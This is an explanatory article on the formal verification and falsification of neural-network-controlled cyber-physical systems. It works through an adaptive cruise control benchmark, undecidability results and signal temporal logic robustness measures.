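# Quantitative verification and explanation of learning-enabled cyber-physical systems

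## What is a learning-enabled cyber-physical system, and what does it mean to verify one?

A cyber-physical system is a machine or physical process controlled by software, such as a car with cruise control, an aircraft on autopilot or a warehouse robot. Sensors measure what the machine is doing, a program computes what it should do next, and motors, brakes or valves carry it out. The system is learning-enabled when at least one part of the program got its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by an engineer. That part, now usually a neural network, is called a learning-enabled component. *Assured Autonomy*, a programme page from DARPA, a US defence research agency that funded some of the early work, defines the term broadly enough to include components that keep learning while in use. Verification tools mostly handle the easier case of a network whose weights no longer change.

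Verifying such a system means proving mathematically that every run allowed by a model of it meets a stated requirement. Testing only samples the runs, and when failures are rare it needs an impractically large number of samples. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, the briefing that introduced the DARPA programme to bidders, cited a RAND Corporation estimate that traditional testing of self-driving cars would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and 6 billion dollars. Quantitative verification adds numbers to the yes-or-no result, such as the margin by which the requirement holds or the share of runs that violate it. Explanation means finding what caused a particular failure.

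### The loop and its parts

The plant is the physical process under control. Its state x is a list of numbers (positions, speeds, accelerations) that, together with the command, fixes what happens next. The controller returns a command u. Writing x′ for the rate at which the state changes, the plant obeys

x′ = f(x, u)

where f holds the physics and, in a learning-enabled system, u is the output of a network. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, write out the pieces separately: the plant is x′ = f(x, u), the measurement is y = g(x), and the network computes u = h(y). Substituting one into the next gives x′ = f(x, h(g(x))). This is the closed loop, and it has no free input left. Each command changes the state, and the changed state changes the next command.

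A digital controller computes its command at discrete times. With a control period of 0.1 seconds, the network reads the state at times 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and the command stays constant between readings. The command therefore changes in steps while the plant moves smoothly.

The function g is often a simple formula that picks a few numbers out of the state, but in some systems it contains a second network. In *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues describe an emergency brake in which one network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a camera image, and another turns that distance and the car's speed into a braking force. The first network, a sensing component, is much harder to reason about than the controller because nobody has an equation for the image the camera will take in a given state.

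One run of the closed loop produces a trace, the record of the state over time. Engineers usually know the starting state only within ranges, so there are infinitely many possible traces. The reachable set at time t contains every state the system could be in at t. Verifying safety means checking that the reachable set contains no state that the requirement forbids at any relevant time.

### A car behind a braking car

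ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition in which the makers of verification tools run them on shared problems. One of these, adaptive cruise control, is small enough to follow by hand. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, set it out as follows. Two cars drive in one lane, and each has a position, a speed and an acceleration, which makes six state variables. For both cars

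acceleration′ = −2 · acceleration + 2 · command − 0.0001 · speed²

so the acceleration closes in on the commanded value with a lag of about half a second, and the last term is air drag. The lead car brakes with a constant command of −2 m/s². The following car takes its command from a network of five layers with 20 neurons each, which reads the set speed (30 m/s), the desired time gap (1.4 s), its own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed. The control period is 0.1 seconds and the horizon five seconds, which makes fifty commands. The starting ranges are:

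| | Lead car | Following car |
|---|---|---|
| Position (m) | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed (m/s) | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 0 |

The distance between the cars must never fall below 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed, which comes to 52 metres at 30 m/s. Sasaki and colleagues introduce the rule as a check for collisions, but it is far stricter, since a run can break it while the cars are still more than 50 metres apart.

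Some arithmetic shows how much the network has to do. Leave out air drag and take the worst starting corner: the lead car at 90 m and 32 m/s, the follower at 11 m and 30.2 m/s, a gap of 79 m. Over five seconds the braking car covers 139.5 m. Suppose the follower ignores everything and holds its speed. It covers 151 m, the gap shrinks to 67.5 m, the rule asks for 52.3 m, and the requirement holds with 15.2 m to spare. A controller that did nothing would pass this benchmark! (It would fail at about 6.7 seconds, so the choice of horizon matters a good deal.)

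Suppose instead that the follower's command is a constant +1 m/s². The follower covers an extra 10.25 m and reaches 34.7 m/s. The gap is 57.3 m but the required gap is 58.6 m, so the requirement fails by 1.3 m. Putting the drag back in raises the margins in both cases by less than half a metre and changes neither result. A five-second proof for this benchmark therefore only shows that the network does not command too much acceleration from any start in the table.

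### Why checking the network alone is not enough

Much of the research on neural network verification leaves out the plant and studies relations between a network's inputs and outputs, especially adversarial robustness, the stability of the output under small changes to the input. A separate competition, VNN-COMP, covers these open-loop questions. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, distinguish verifying a network from verifying a control loop by whether the requirement is a condition on the network's outputs or on the plant's states.

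Adversarial robustness does not guarantee that the loop is safe. A network that always outputs an acceleration of +1 m/s² is perfectly robust, because no change to its input changes its output, yet it breaks the distance rule.

A loop can be safe even if its network is not adversarially robust. For example, a network might command an acceleration of 0 when the measured gap is above 70 m and −2 m/s² when it is just below. An error of a few centimetres near 70 m then turns coasting into braking, so the network fails any strict test of stability. But every command is zero or less, so the follower is never faster or further forward than the coasting car, which stays safe with 15.2 m to spare.

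Whether the loop is safe depends on how the plant adds up fifty commands, which adversarial robustness does not measure. A network property can still serve as a premise in a safety argument if someone derives it from the plant. For instance, if the network never commands more than +0.5 m/s² on the states in question, the same arithmetic shows that the loop is safe with 6.9 m to spare. Tuncali and colleagues say that results about a network could support system safety in this way if there were a model of the surroundings that combined easily with those results, but that such models are difficult to obtain. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) extend the point from the small networks of 2018 to vehicles and robots that carry large language and vision models. They argue that even a formally verified property of a model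 gives practical assurance only once someone has connected it to the requirements of the system around it.

### Five tasks

Specification turns an informal requirement, such as "keep a safe distance", into a formula. The formula here requires that distance minus 10 minus 1.4 times own speed be at least zero at every time t from 0 to 5 seconds. People chose the 10, the 1.4 and the five seconds, and no tool can prove that the formula is the right one.

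Falsification is a search for one trace that violates the formula. If it finds one, it returns the starting state, so anyone can simulate the violation again. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that the system satisfies the formula. For example, the controller stuck at +1 m/s² satisfies the formula by a margin of about 22 metres from the most favourable corner of the table. If starting states are drawn uniformly at random from the table, only about one in 200 leads to a violation (ignoring drag), so a hundred random simulations would miss the fault about six times in ten. Good falsification methods therefore steer the search towards likely violations.

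A proof covers all traces at once. Tools typically compute an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain the reachable set but may be larger. If this set contains no forbidden states, the answer "verified" holds for every run of the model. If it does contain some, the model may really reach them, or they may be in the set only because it is too large, so the tool has to return "unknown". The competition's result tables therefore list each result as verified, falsified or unknown.

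Estimating a probability gives a number between 0 and 1, usually with a confidence level. The "one in 200" above is such a number. It depends on an assumption about how likely each start is, which the benchmark does not specify because the table gives only ranges. If short gaps are common on the road in question, the true probability is higher.

Synthesis produces a controller, ideally with a reason to trust it. A controller can trivially satisfy the distance rule alone for five seconds by never accelerating. The task becomes a design problem when the car must also return to its set speed once the road clears.

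A yes-or-no verdict omits most of what an engineer would want to know. Constant commands of 0 and +0.9 m/s² both pass the benchmark, but the first has a margin of 15.2 m and the second 0.3 m. A distance sensor that reads half a metre too long could hide a failure in the second case but not in the first. Similarly, a "no" does not distinguish a crash from a shortfall of 1.3 m at a gap of 57 m. The robustness value is the signed margin along a trace, positive when the requirement holds and negative when it fails.

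### Why no tool can settle every case

The general problem is undecidable, which means no program can accept every such system as input, always stop, and always answer correctly. Even without a neural network, rich enough dynamics can simulate a computer. Deciding whether the system ever enters a given state would then include deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which no algorithm can do. *POLAR-Express* (2023), a paper on a tool for neural control loops, states that exact reachability is undecidable for general nonlinear dynamics.

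Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that reachability is undecidable even when the plant merely copies the network's command into the next state. In their proof, the state holds the current line number of a program and the values of two counters. The program can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. A network with six hidden layers can carry out one program step, and the control loop runs the whole program by feeding each output back in as the next input. The system reaches the program's last line exactly when the program halts, so deciding reachability would mean solving the halting problem for these two-counter machines, which is undecidable.

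That construction needs unlimited time. For a copying plant and a fixed number of steps, the question is decidable, because a ReLU network (one whose neurons compute the larger of their input and zero) maps a region with flat sides to finitely many such regions, which a program can list. Without a time limit, Schilling and Zimmermann show that violations can still be detected for a class of plants that, they say, includes the dynamics of adaptive cruise controls. A procedure that checks one step, then two, then three will eventually find a violation if there is one, but it will run forever if the system is safe.

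The network by itself is hard to verify for a different reason. Deciding whether some input from a given region can drive a ReLU network's output into a forbidden region is decidable but NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but a method that was fast on every network would also give fast methods for many well-known problems for which nobody has found one. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input through or returns zero. If that choice is fixed for every neuron, the network becomes linear and the check is quick. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10³⁰ for a ReLU network the size of the cruise controller, which has 100 neurons. Katz and colleagues gave the first proof of NP-completeness in 2017. Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in it in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), where they also traced the hardness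 to the number of ReLU neurons. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the problem stays hard for networks made only of ReLU neurons.

For networks with smooth neurons, it is not even known whether verification is decidable in general. *Verisig* (2018) proves that it is for networks with one hidden layer, but its proof for deeper networks assumes Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory.

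These are all worst-case results. They rule out a tool that always succeeds quickly, but tools could still succeed on the systems people build.

### From hybrid systems to neural controllers

The field grew out of the verification of hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with discrete switches, as a thermostat does. By 2013, tools for this included Flow*, which computes a set containing every state that a nonlinear hybrid system can reach. Neural network verification was a separate, smaller effort, and some of its earliest methods could handle at most 20 hidden neurons, according to Tran and Xiang.

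The two lines of research met around 2018. Tuncali and colleagues proved that a simulated car under a neural controller stays near a straight path, for controllers of up to a thousand neurons, and called this the first attempt at verifying a closed-loop model of an autonomous system. That claim is debatable, since a reachability method for neural controllers on piecewise linear plants appeared at a conference the same month. In October 2018, Xiang, Musau and colleagues published a long survey, *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*. They doubted that anyone would ever verify all parts of an autonomous system and put more hope in monitoring during operation. *Verisig*, which appeared a month later, rewrites the network as a hybrid system, so that the whole loop becomes a problem that Flow* can already handle. Sherlock, ReachNN and NNV followed in 2019, as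 did the first ARCH-COMP contest for neural controllers.

DARPA began funding this work in the same years. Its August 2017 announcement of the Assured Autonomy program argued that existing safety standards assumed a human in the loop and a system that stops learning once in service (DARPA, 2017). Neema put the state of the art at "10+ dimensions", with "N/A" for learned components, and outlined a goal of 100 dimensions with four to six learned components by the third phase. The first phase ended with demonstrations on a taxiing aircraft, a military ground vehicle and an underwater vehicle. The aircraft's software detected and steered around an obstacle, and stopped the plane when something obscured the camera. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) quotes Neema as saying that important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world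 deployment.

The eighth contest for neural controllers, held in 2026, gives one measure of progress since 2017. Four tools took part, on twelve benchmarks, and the largest plants (an airplane and a quadrotor) have twelve state variables. That is much closer to Neema's "10+" of 2017 than to his hundred. The comparison is rough, because Neema offered his figures only as an illustration and the organisers pick problems that several tools can attempt.

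## How is the distance between behaviour and requirement measured?

The distance rule for the cruise control car is one inequality that must hold for five seconds. Many requirements have more structure. For example, "Whenever the gap gets short, open it again within three seconds" contains a condition, a deadline and a recovery. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements, introduced by Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic in 2004 for monitoring signals. A later addition gives every STL formula a robustness value.

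### The language

The smallest STL formula is a predicate, an inequality h(x) ≥ 0 about the state at a single moment. For the car, let

m = lead position − own position − 10 − 1.4 · own speed

be the margin in metres, so that m ≥ 0 is the distance rule at one moment. Three operations build larger formulas out of smaller ones: "not φ", "φ and ψ", and "φ until[a,b] ψ". An "until" formula requires ψ to hold at some moment between a and b seconds from now, and φ to hold from now up to that moment.

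The other operators are shorthand. "φ or ψ" means φ and ψ are not both false, and "if φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ". "Eventually[a,b] φ" is an "until" whose first part is trivially true, and "always[a,b] φ" means "not φ" never happens between a and b. The distance rule becomes always[0,5] (m ≥ 0). Operators can be nested, as in always[0,2] (if m < 10 then eventually[0,3] m ≥ 15). Checking this formula requires five seconds of trace, because the three-second window can start as late as second 2.

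Definitions of "until" vary slightly between tools. *STLSat* (Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues, 2026) compares STL with a close relative, mission-time linear temporal logic. For "φ until ψ" over the interval [a, b], the paper's version of STL requires φ to hold from now through the moment when ψ holds. Mission-time linear temporal logic requires φ to hold only from a onwards, and φ may fail at the moment ψ holds. Anyone who moves a requirement from one tool to another has to check which definition each tool uses.

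### Computing the value

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, gave the recursive rule for metric temporal logic, from which STL differs little. Donzé and Maler carried it over to STL in 2010 and added measures of timing. Write ρ(φ, t) for the value of φ from time t on a given trace:

| Formula | Value at time t |
|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) |
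| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | for each t′ between t + a and t + b, the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ, ·) from t to t′; then the largest of these results |

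The minimum appears wherever everything has to go right, so the weakest part decides. The maximum appears wherever one success is enough.

Suppose one run of the car has margins m of 30, 22, 14, 9, 11 and 16 metres at seconds 0 to 5. The formula always[0,5] (m ≥ 0) has the value 9, the lowest margin. The formula eventually[3,5] (m ≥ 15) has the value 1, the largest of the predicate's values at seconds 3, 4 and 5, which are 9 − 15 = −6, 11 − 15 = −4 and 16 − 15 = 1. The conjunction of the two formulas has the value min(9, 1) = 1.

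Evaluating an "until" formula, such as (m ≥ 8.5) until[3,5] (m ≥ 15), also requires comparing the possible moments of recovery. The value of the left predicate never drops below 9 − 8.5 = 0.5. Recovery at second 3 gives min(−6, 0.5) = −6, second 4 gives min(−4, 0.5) = −4, and second 5 gives min(1, 0.5) = 0.5. The formula's value is the largest of these, 0.5.

A monitor that has seen only the first three seconds can bound these numbers but cannot yet know them.

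### What the sign and the size guarantee

By the soundness theorem, which Fainekos and Pappas proved for their version, a trace satisfies the formula if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. A minimum is positive only if all its parts are, a maximum only if at least one is, and a sign change swaps the positive and negative cases.

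A value of zero does not determine whether a requirement is satisfied. The predicates m ≥ 0 and m > 0 both have the value 0 when the margin m is exactly zero, yet the first is true and the second is false. Fainekos and Pappas explain that the distance to a region's boundary is the same whether or not the boundary belongs to the region. Some papers, including *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), still count zero as satisfied. Under that convention, a trace with m = 0 satisfies both m ≥ 0 and its negation, since −0 is also 0. This rarely matters for measured data, which almost never give a margin of exactly zero, but it can matter when an optimiser pushes a trajectory to the boundary.

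Fainekos and Pappas also use the size of the value to guarantee the verdict for nearby traces. Any trace that stays within a tube of radius |ρ| around the original at all times gets the same verdict. This is because a minimum or maximum changes by less than ε when each of its inputs changes by less than ε, so a value of size ε cannot cross zero.

This holds as stated only if each predicate's value is a distance in state space, which is how Fainekos and Pappas define it. STL tools normally use h(x) directly, and h(x) can be larger than that distance. For example, the predicate 2x ≥ 0 has the value 2 at x = 1, but moving x by 1.5 makes it false. *Logical Signal Processing* (Basnet and Abbas, 2020) restates the tube theorem for arbitrary functions h, with an extra condition.

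### When the value is a true distance

If both cars' positions and the follower's speed each change by at most e, the margin changes by at most e + e + 1.4e = 3.4e. The worst case has the lead car further back, the follower further forward, and the follower faster. With a value of 9, the requirement is guaranteed to hold only if the error in each variable is below 9/3.4, or about 2.6 (2.6 m for positions and 2.6 m/s for speed). For the conjunction above, which has a value of 1, the limit is less than 0.3. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) gives the general argument that a bound on how fast the predicates change with the signal also applies to the whole formula, because minimums and maximums preserve it.

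The answer also depends on how one measures distance between states. With straight-line distance instead of a separate limit on each variable, the divisor is √(1 + 1 + 1.4²) ≈ 2, and the same value of 9 corresponds to a distance of about 4.5.

Even with perfectly scaled predicates, the computed value can be smaller than the true distance to the nearest trace with the opposite verdict. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and is required to lie in (−1, 2) or (−2, 1) at every moment. Together the intervals cover (−2, 2), so the signal would have to move by 2 to violate the requirement. The recursion computes the distance to the edge of each interval separately, which is 1 in both cases, and returns max(1, 1) = 1. In a more extreme example, the signal must be at least 0 or at most 0 at every moment. No signal can violate this requirement, so the true distance is infinite,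 but the computed value for a signal that stays at 0 is 0.

Any error makes the estimate too small, never too large. Fainekos and Pappas also prove that there is no error when a trace satisfies a formula built only from predicates, "and" and "always", or violates one built only from predicates, "or" and "eventually". The distance rule is of the "always" kind, so a trace that keeps it can move by exactly 9/3.4 before breaking it.

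### What happens between the samples

The six margins above are readings taken once per second, so they can miss a violation that happens between readings. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) gives an example in which a robot's sampled positions are all clear of an obstacle, but the path between two of them runs through the obstacle. The value computed from the samples is positive even though the robot collides.

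Fainekos and Pappas close this gap by requiring that the signal be physically unable to move further than the value between two samples. Suppose the car's margin cannot change faster than 10 m/s. Between the readings of 9 and 11 metres, it could at worst fall for 0.4 seconds and then climb for 0.6, reaching a low of 5 metres. The lowest possible margin is higher in the other intervals, so the distance rule holds at every moment between 0 and 5 seconds.

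Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead use sampling to make verification decidable. Like reachability, checking a system against an STL formula in continuous time is undecidable in general. They assume that signals stay constant between clock ticks, which gives STL formulas exact discrete counterparts. They translate these into linear temporal logic, an older language with no numerical deadlines, and use SPIN, an established checker, to check the system against them. They apply the method to a 33-node model of the heart's electrical conduction, where one requirement is that the ventricles activate 180 to 240 milliseconds after the atria.

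The assumption is strong for a physical signal. Roop and colleagues suggest that sampling at more than twice the signal's highest frequency is enough to satisfy it. That rate makes it possible to reconstruct the signal, but checking only the samples against a threshold can still miss a crossing. For example, three samples per period of a sine wave can have the values 0.5, 0.5 and −1 and miss the peak at 1. The condition of Fainekos and Pappas is safer here because it limits how far the signal can move.

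Basnet and Abbas object that no instrument can measure a signal at a single instant, because every sensor averages over some stretch of time or space. They redefine predicates to include that averaging and prove that the resulting value is still sound and still defines a tube around the signal. The guarantee then applies to the averaged signal, so a violation much shorter than the averaging window may go undetected.

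### One bad instant hides the others

A run that dips to 9 metres once and otherwise stays 30 metres clear gets the same value as the run above, which spends half its time below 15 metres. Mehdipour and colleagues call this locality, because a single time point sets the value. They call it masking when one part of a formula hides the contributions of all the others.

*Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) makes an obvious fix, replacing the minimum in "always" with the mean over the interval. This also reduces the computation needed for planning. For a linear system and a formula without "or", a simplified version of the measure leads to a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. However, the mean is not sound, because it can be positive even when a run violates the formula.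 For example, a run with margins of 30, 22, 14, −3, 11 and 16 breaks the distance rule but has an average of +15. Lindemann and Dimarogonas therefore add separate constraints to their controller to make sure that it satisfies the formula.

Mehdipour and colleagues keep the sign correct by treating satisfaction and violation differently. They scale all signals into a fixed range. If the condition under "always" holds at every time step, they add 1 to each score, take the geometric mean, and subtract 1. If it fails at any step, they set the non-negative scores to zero and average over all steps. The table compares the measures for the distance rule on three runs, with margins divided by 50 for the arithmetic-geometric score. The soft minimum is a smooth substitute for the minimum, and its formula is given below.

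| Margins (m) | Minimum | Average | Arithmetic-geometric | Soft minimum (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 22, 14, 9, 11, 16 | 9 | 17 | 0.33 | 8.87 |
| 30, 30, 30, 9, 30, 30 | 9 | 26.5 | 0.52 | 9.00 |
| 30, 22, 14, −3, 11, 16 | −3 | 15 | −0.01 | −3.00 |

The arithmetic-geometric score distinguishes the first two runs and still flags the third, but it does not provide the tube. If the lowest margin in the first run shrinks from 9 metres to just above zero, the score falls only from 0.33 to 0.30, although almost any disturbance would now break the rule. When the margin reaches zero, the score jumps to 0. So a high score does not mean that the run is far from a violation. The scaling also requires known bounds on every signal.

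Averaging across different requirements can also understate a violation and hide which requirement caused it. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a conjunction whose two parts have the values −100 and 0.1, for which a measure based on generalised means returns −50.

### Flat gradients and smooth substitutes

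Programs that search for violations by driving the value down, and training methods that use it as a reward, need information about which change to the trace would help. A minimum provides little of this information. In the first run of the table, the minimum's derivative is 1 with respect to the margin at second 3 and 0 with respect to the other five. When two margins tie for lowest, the derivative does not exist. An exact alternative is to encode the minima and maxima with yes-or-no variables in a mixed-integer program, but Halder and colleagues point out that the number of such variables makes the computing time exponential.

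Smooth versions replace the minimum of a₁, …, aₙ with −(1/k) · ln(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₙ)), and the maximum with (1/k) · ln(e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·aₙ)). Every instant then contributes to the gradient, and the result differs from the exact minimum or maximum by at most ln(n)/k. Mehdipour and colleagues say that such approximations lose soundness, but Halder and colleagues compare eleven measures, one of them smooth, and state that all are sound.

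Both claims can be true, because they concern different smooth formulas. The soft minimum never exceeds the real minimum, so it is conservative. The soft maximum is never below the real maximum, so it can be positive even when the requirement is violated. For example, if "eventually" covers three instants and the predicate misses by 0.5 at each, the true value is −0.5, but the soft maximum with k = 1 is −0.5 + ln 3, or about +0.6.

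A different smooth maximum, the average of the aᵢ weighted by e^(k·aᵢ), avoids this. An average never exceeds its largest entry, and for the three near misses this one is −0.5. If "not" appears only in front of predicates in a formula, using this maximum with the soft minimum gives a value that never exceeds the exact one, so a positive value guarantees that the formula is satisfied.

With the soft minimum, a negative result no longer guarantees a violation. If the margin is 0.05 metres at all six instants, the car keeps the distance rule, but the soft minimum with k = 1 is 0.05 − ln 6, about −1.7. Halder and colleagues call the missing property reverse soundness. A planner can work without it, though it will reject some good trajectories, but a search for violations needs it to avoid false alarms. Raising k shrinks the error but again concentrates nearly all the gradient on the worst instant.

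### Metres against metres per second

The value of a conjunction is the smallest of its parts' margins, regardless of their units. If the car has 2 metres to spare on distance and 1 m/s to spare on a speed limit, the value is 1, and speed determines it. If speed is measured in km/h instead, its margin becomes 3.6, so the value is 2 and distance determines it. The change of units doesn't affect whether the requirement is met, but it gives an optimiser a different objective.

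Dividing each predicate's value by its typical range makes the values comparable, and weights can express that some requirements matter more. The measure stays sound as long as every weight is positive, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) proves this for its weighted version of STL. However, the result no longer has a physical unit, and someone has to choose the weights. Halder and colleagues say that good weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misread.

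Halder and colleagues rank the requirements by priority. Their planner for a car that meets a broken-down vehicle puts avoiding a collision first, making progress second and staying in lane third. It compares trajectories on the first requirement and moves to the next only to break a tie. If the planner compared exact values, a tiny difference on the first requirement would outweigh a large one on the second. For example, a trajectory with violations of 3.005 and 100 would beat one with violations of 3.006 and 2. Halder and colleagues therefore sort violations into bands, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or by 1 km/h counts the same and exceeding it by 10 km/h counts as worse. However, people must still choose the bands, and coarse bands can reverse the order of two trajectories.

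Conditional requirements have a related problem, because even a very high value can mean that the required behaviour was never tested. The nested formula from earlier, always[0,2] (if m < 10 then eventually[0,3] m ≥ 15), has the value 4 on the example run. This value comes from second 2, where the margin of 14 metres is 4 metres above the 10-metre threshold. The condition never arose between seconds 0 and 2, so the run contains no evidence about whether the car recovers in time. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* goes further and assigns plus infinity to a requirement whose triggering event has not happened.

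### Lateness

A second run with margins of 30, 22, 14, 9, 16 and 16 metres recovers to 16 metres at second 4, one second earlier than the original run. Both runs have the value 1 for eventually[3,5] (m ≥ 15), although the original run met its deadline at the last possible moment, second 5.

Time robustness measures this in seconds. Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications*, set out the definition, which goes back to Donzé and Maler. Let χ(t) be +1 when a predicate is true at time t and −1 when it is false. The left time robustness of the predicate is

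θ⁻(t) = χ(t) · (the longest τ for which χ stays the same from t − τ to t)

and the right time robustness θ⁺(t) looks forward, from t to t + τ. Negation, minimum and maximum then combine these numbers exactly as before. (Halder and colleagues swap the names and call the forward-looking version "left".)

In the second run, m ≥ 15 has already been true for one second by second 5, so the formula's left time robustness is 1 and the run would still pass if everything happened one second later. In the original run, m ≥ 15 has only just become true at second 5, so the left time robustness is 0. A one-second delay would move the 11-metre reading to second 5 and break the requirement.

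Rodionova and colleagues prove the matching soundness theorem, in which a positive value means the requirement is satisfied, a negative value means it is violated, and zero is again inconclusive. Zeros are common in sampled time because every predicate that changes its truth value passes through one. The measure also changes in jumps, so gradient methods fail, and they use a mixed-integer program for linear systems. It also ignores size, so missing the distance rule for two seconds counts the same whether the miss is a centimetre or ten metres.

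Halder and colleagues combine both kinds of measurement by adding the duration of a violation, as a share of the planning horizon, to its size, using a weight w. In their example, two overtaking trajectories leave the lane by the same distance, so the ordinary value is the same for both, even though only one returns. The combined measure is still sound and reverse sound. To choose w, one must decide how many metres outside the lane are as bad as a second there.

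*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the plain minimum and maximum as still the most common choice in testing and monitoring, despite the many repairs available. This makes sense because a tester needs a value whose sign correctly indicates both satisfaction and violation and whose size is in units an engineer can interpret, and the alternatives give up some of this. Some recent work keeps the minimum and maximum and enlarges the language. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) defines a sound value for a richer logic. In one example, a signal must settle within 10 time units and stay settled for 8, and the value comes from the 8-unit window in which the signal varies least, wherever it settles.

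### Requirements that no trace can meet

If every run anyone tries has a negative value, the controller may be bad, or the requirements may contradict each other. Melani, Bartocci and Chiari (2025), in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*, give an example with two rules for an angle in a railway system, with time in whole steps:

- at every step from 3 to 50, the angle must reach at least 80 somewhere between 5 and 20 steps later;
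- whenever the angle is at least 80 between steps 10 and 60, it must stay below 60 from 20 to 40 steps later.

No signal can satisfy both rules, though each looks reasonable on its own. Applied at step 5, the first rule requires an angle of at least 80 at some step s between 10 and 25. The second rule then requires the angle to stay below 60 from step s + 20 to step s + 40. But the first rule, applied at step s + 15, requires an angle of at least 80 at some step between s + 20 and s + 35, where the second rule keeps it below 60.

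A program can always settle such questions when time advances in whole steps and intervals are bounded. The problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the length of the formulas. Melani and colleagues built a method that branches over the ways to satisfy a formula and skips time steps at which nothing new happens.

That shortcut was wrong. Zamponi and colleagues, who include two of the three people behind the original, found a contradictory formula that the tool accepted. For every step from 0 to 5, p must hold either at that step or two steps later. The formula also requires q to hold from step 3 to step 5, and p and q can't hold at the same step. Since q rules out p at step 3, p must hold at step 5, where q rules it out again. The old program jumped from step 3 to step 5 and moved the pending requirement to step 7, where it caused no conflict. Melani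 and colleagues had published a proof that their method was correct, but both a proof and the program that implements the method can contain errors.

Zamponi and colleagues give a corrected method with new proofs. Given three irrigation requirements, their tool finds the contradiction in under a second and identifies the two requirements that conflict.

### The margin of a run and the tolerance of a system

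All the values so far describe one recorded run. The tolerance of 2.6 metres in the cruise control example means that the recorded trace could shift by up to that much without changing the verdict. It does not mean that the car can handle a sensor error of 2.6 metres, because a sensor error changes the network's input, and therefore its commands and the rest of the run.

Fainekos and Pappas describe one way to extend a result from a single simulated run to many runs. If all runs from nearby starting states stay within a distance δ of the simulated run, and the simulated run's value (measured as a distance) is larger than δ, then all of those runs satisfy the formula. The hard part is proving that the runs stay within δ.

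*Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses a list of parameters δ to describe possible changes in the system and its surroundings, such as a heavier load, a stronger motor or a biased sensor. It defines a controller's robustness as the largest set of values of δ for which every run satisfies the STL formula. To prevent confusion, it renames the robustness value of a single run the "STL satisfaction value". In one example, a controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart. The pole stays upright when the controller's command produces the expected force of 10 newtons, but falls when the same command produces 20 newtons.

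The cruise control car shows how much the two notions can differ. The follower that holds its speed has 15.2 metres to spare from the worst starting corner. Each 1 m/s² of braking by the lead car beyond the benchmark's 2 m/s² reduces this margin by 10.25 metres (ignoring drag), so the follower tolerates braking commands down to about −3.5 m/s². A second follower could hold its speed in the same way while the lead car brakes at up to 2 m/s², but brake hard if the lead car brakes harder. It would tolerate much stronger braking, but no measurement on the benchmark run could reveal this, because both followers produce the same runs there, with the same robustness values.

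Zhang and colleagues say that finding the full set of tolerable parameters is computationally infeasible, because it would require a proof about all runs for each parameter setting, and the set can have any shape. They instead look for the smallest change that leads to a violation, because they consider small deviations the most likely in practice.

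## How do engineers search for a run that breaks the requirement?

Falsification treats the search for a violation as a minimisation problem. Write ρ(x₀, u) for the robustness value of the run that starts in state x₀ and receives the input signal u. The input signal covers whatever changes from outside during the run, such as a driver's use of the pedals. The search tries to

minimise ρ(x₀, u) over all permitted x₀ and u

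and stops at the first negative value, since one violation is enough. It needs only a simulator, so it also works on industrial models for which nobody has written out the equations.

A program can't search over all possible signals, so engineers first describe each signal by a few numbers. In one standard benchmark, a driver controls the first of five cars for 100 seconds with a throttle and a brake. If each pedal can change position every 5 seconds, an input is a list of 40 numbers. The program picks a list, simulates the run, computes ρ and uses the result to choose the next list. It continues until ρ is negative or it reaches its limit on simulations.

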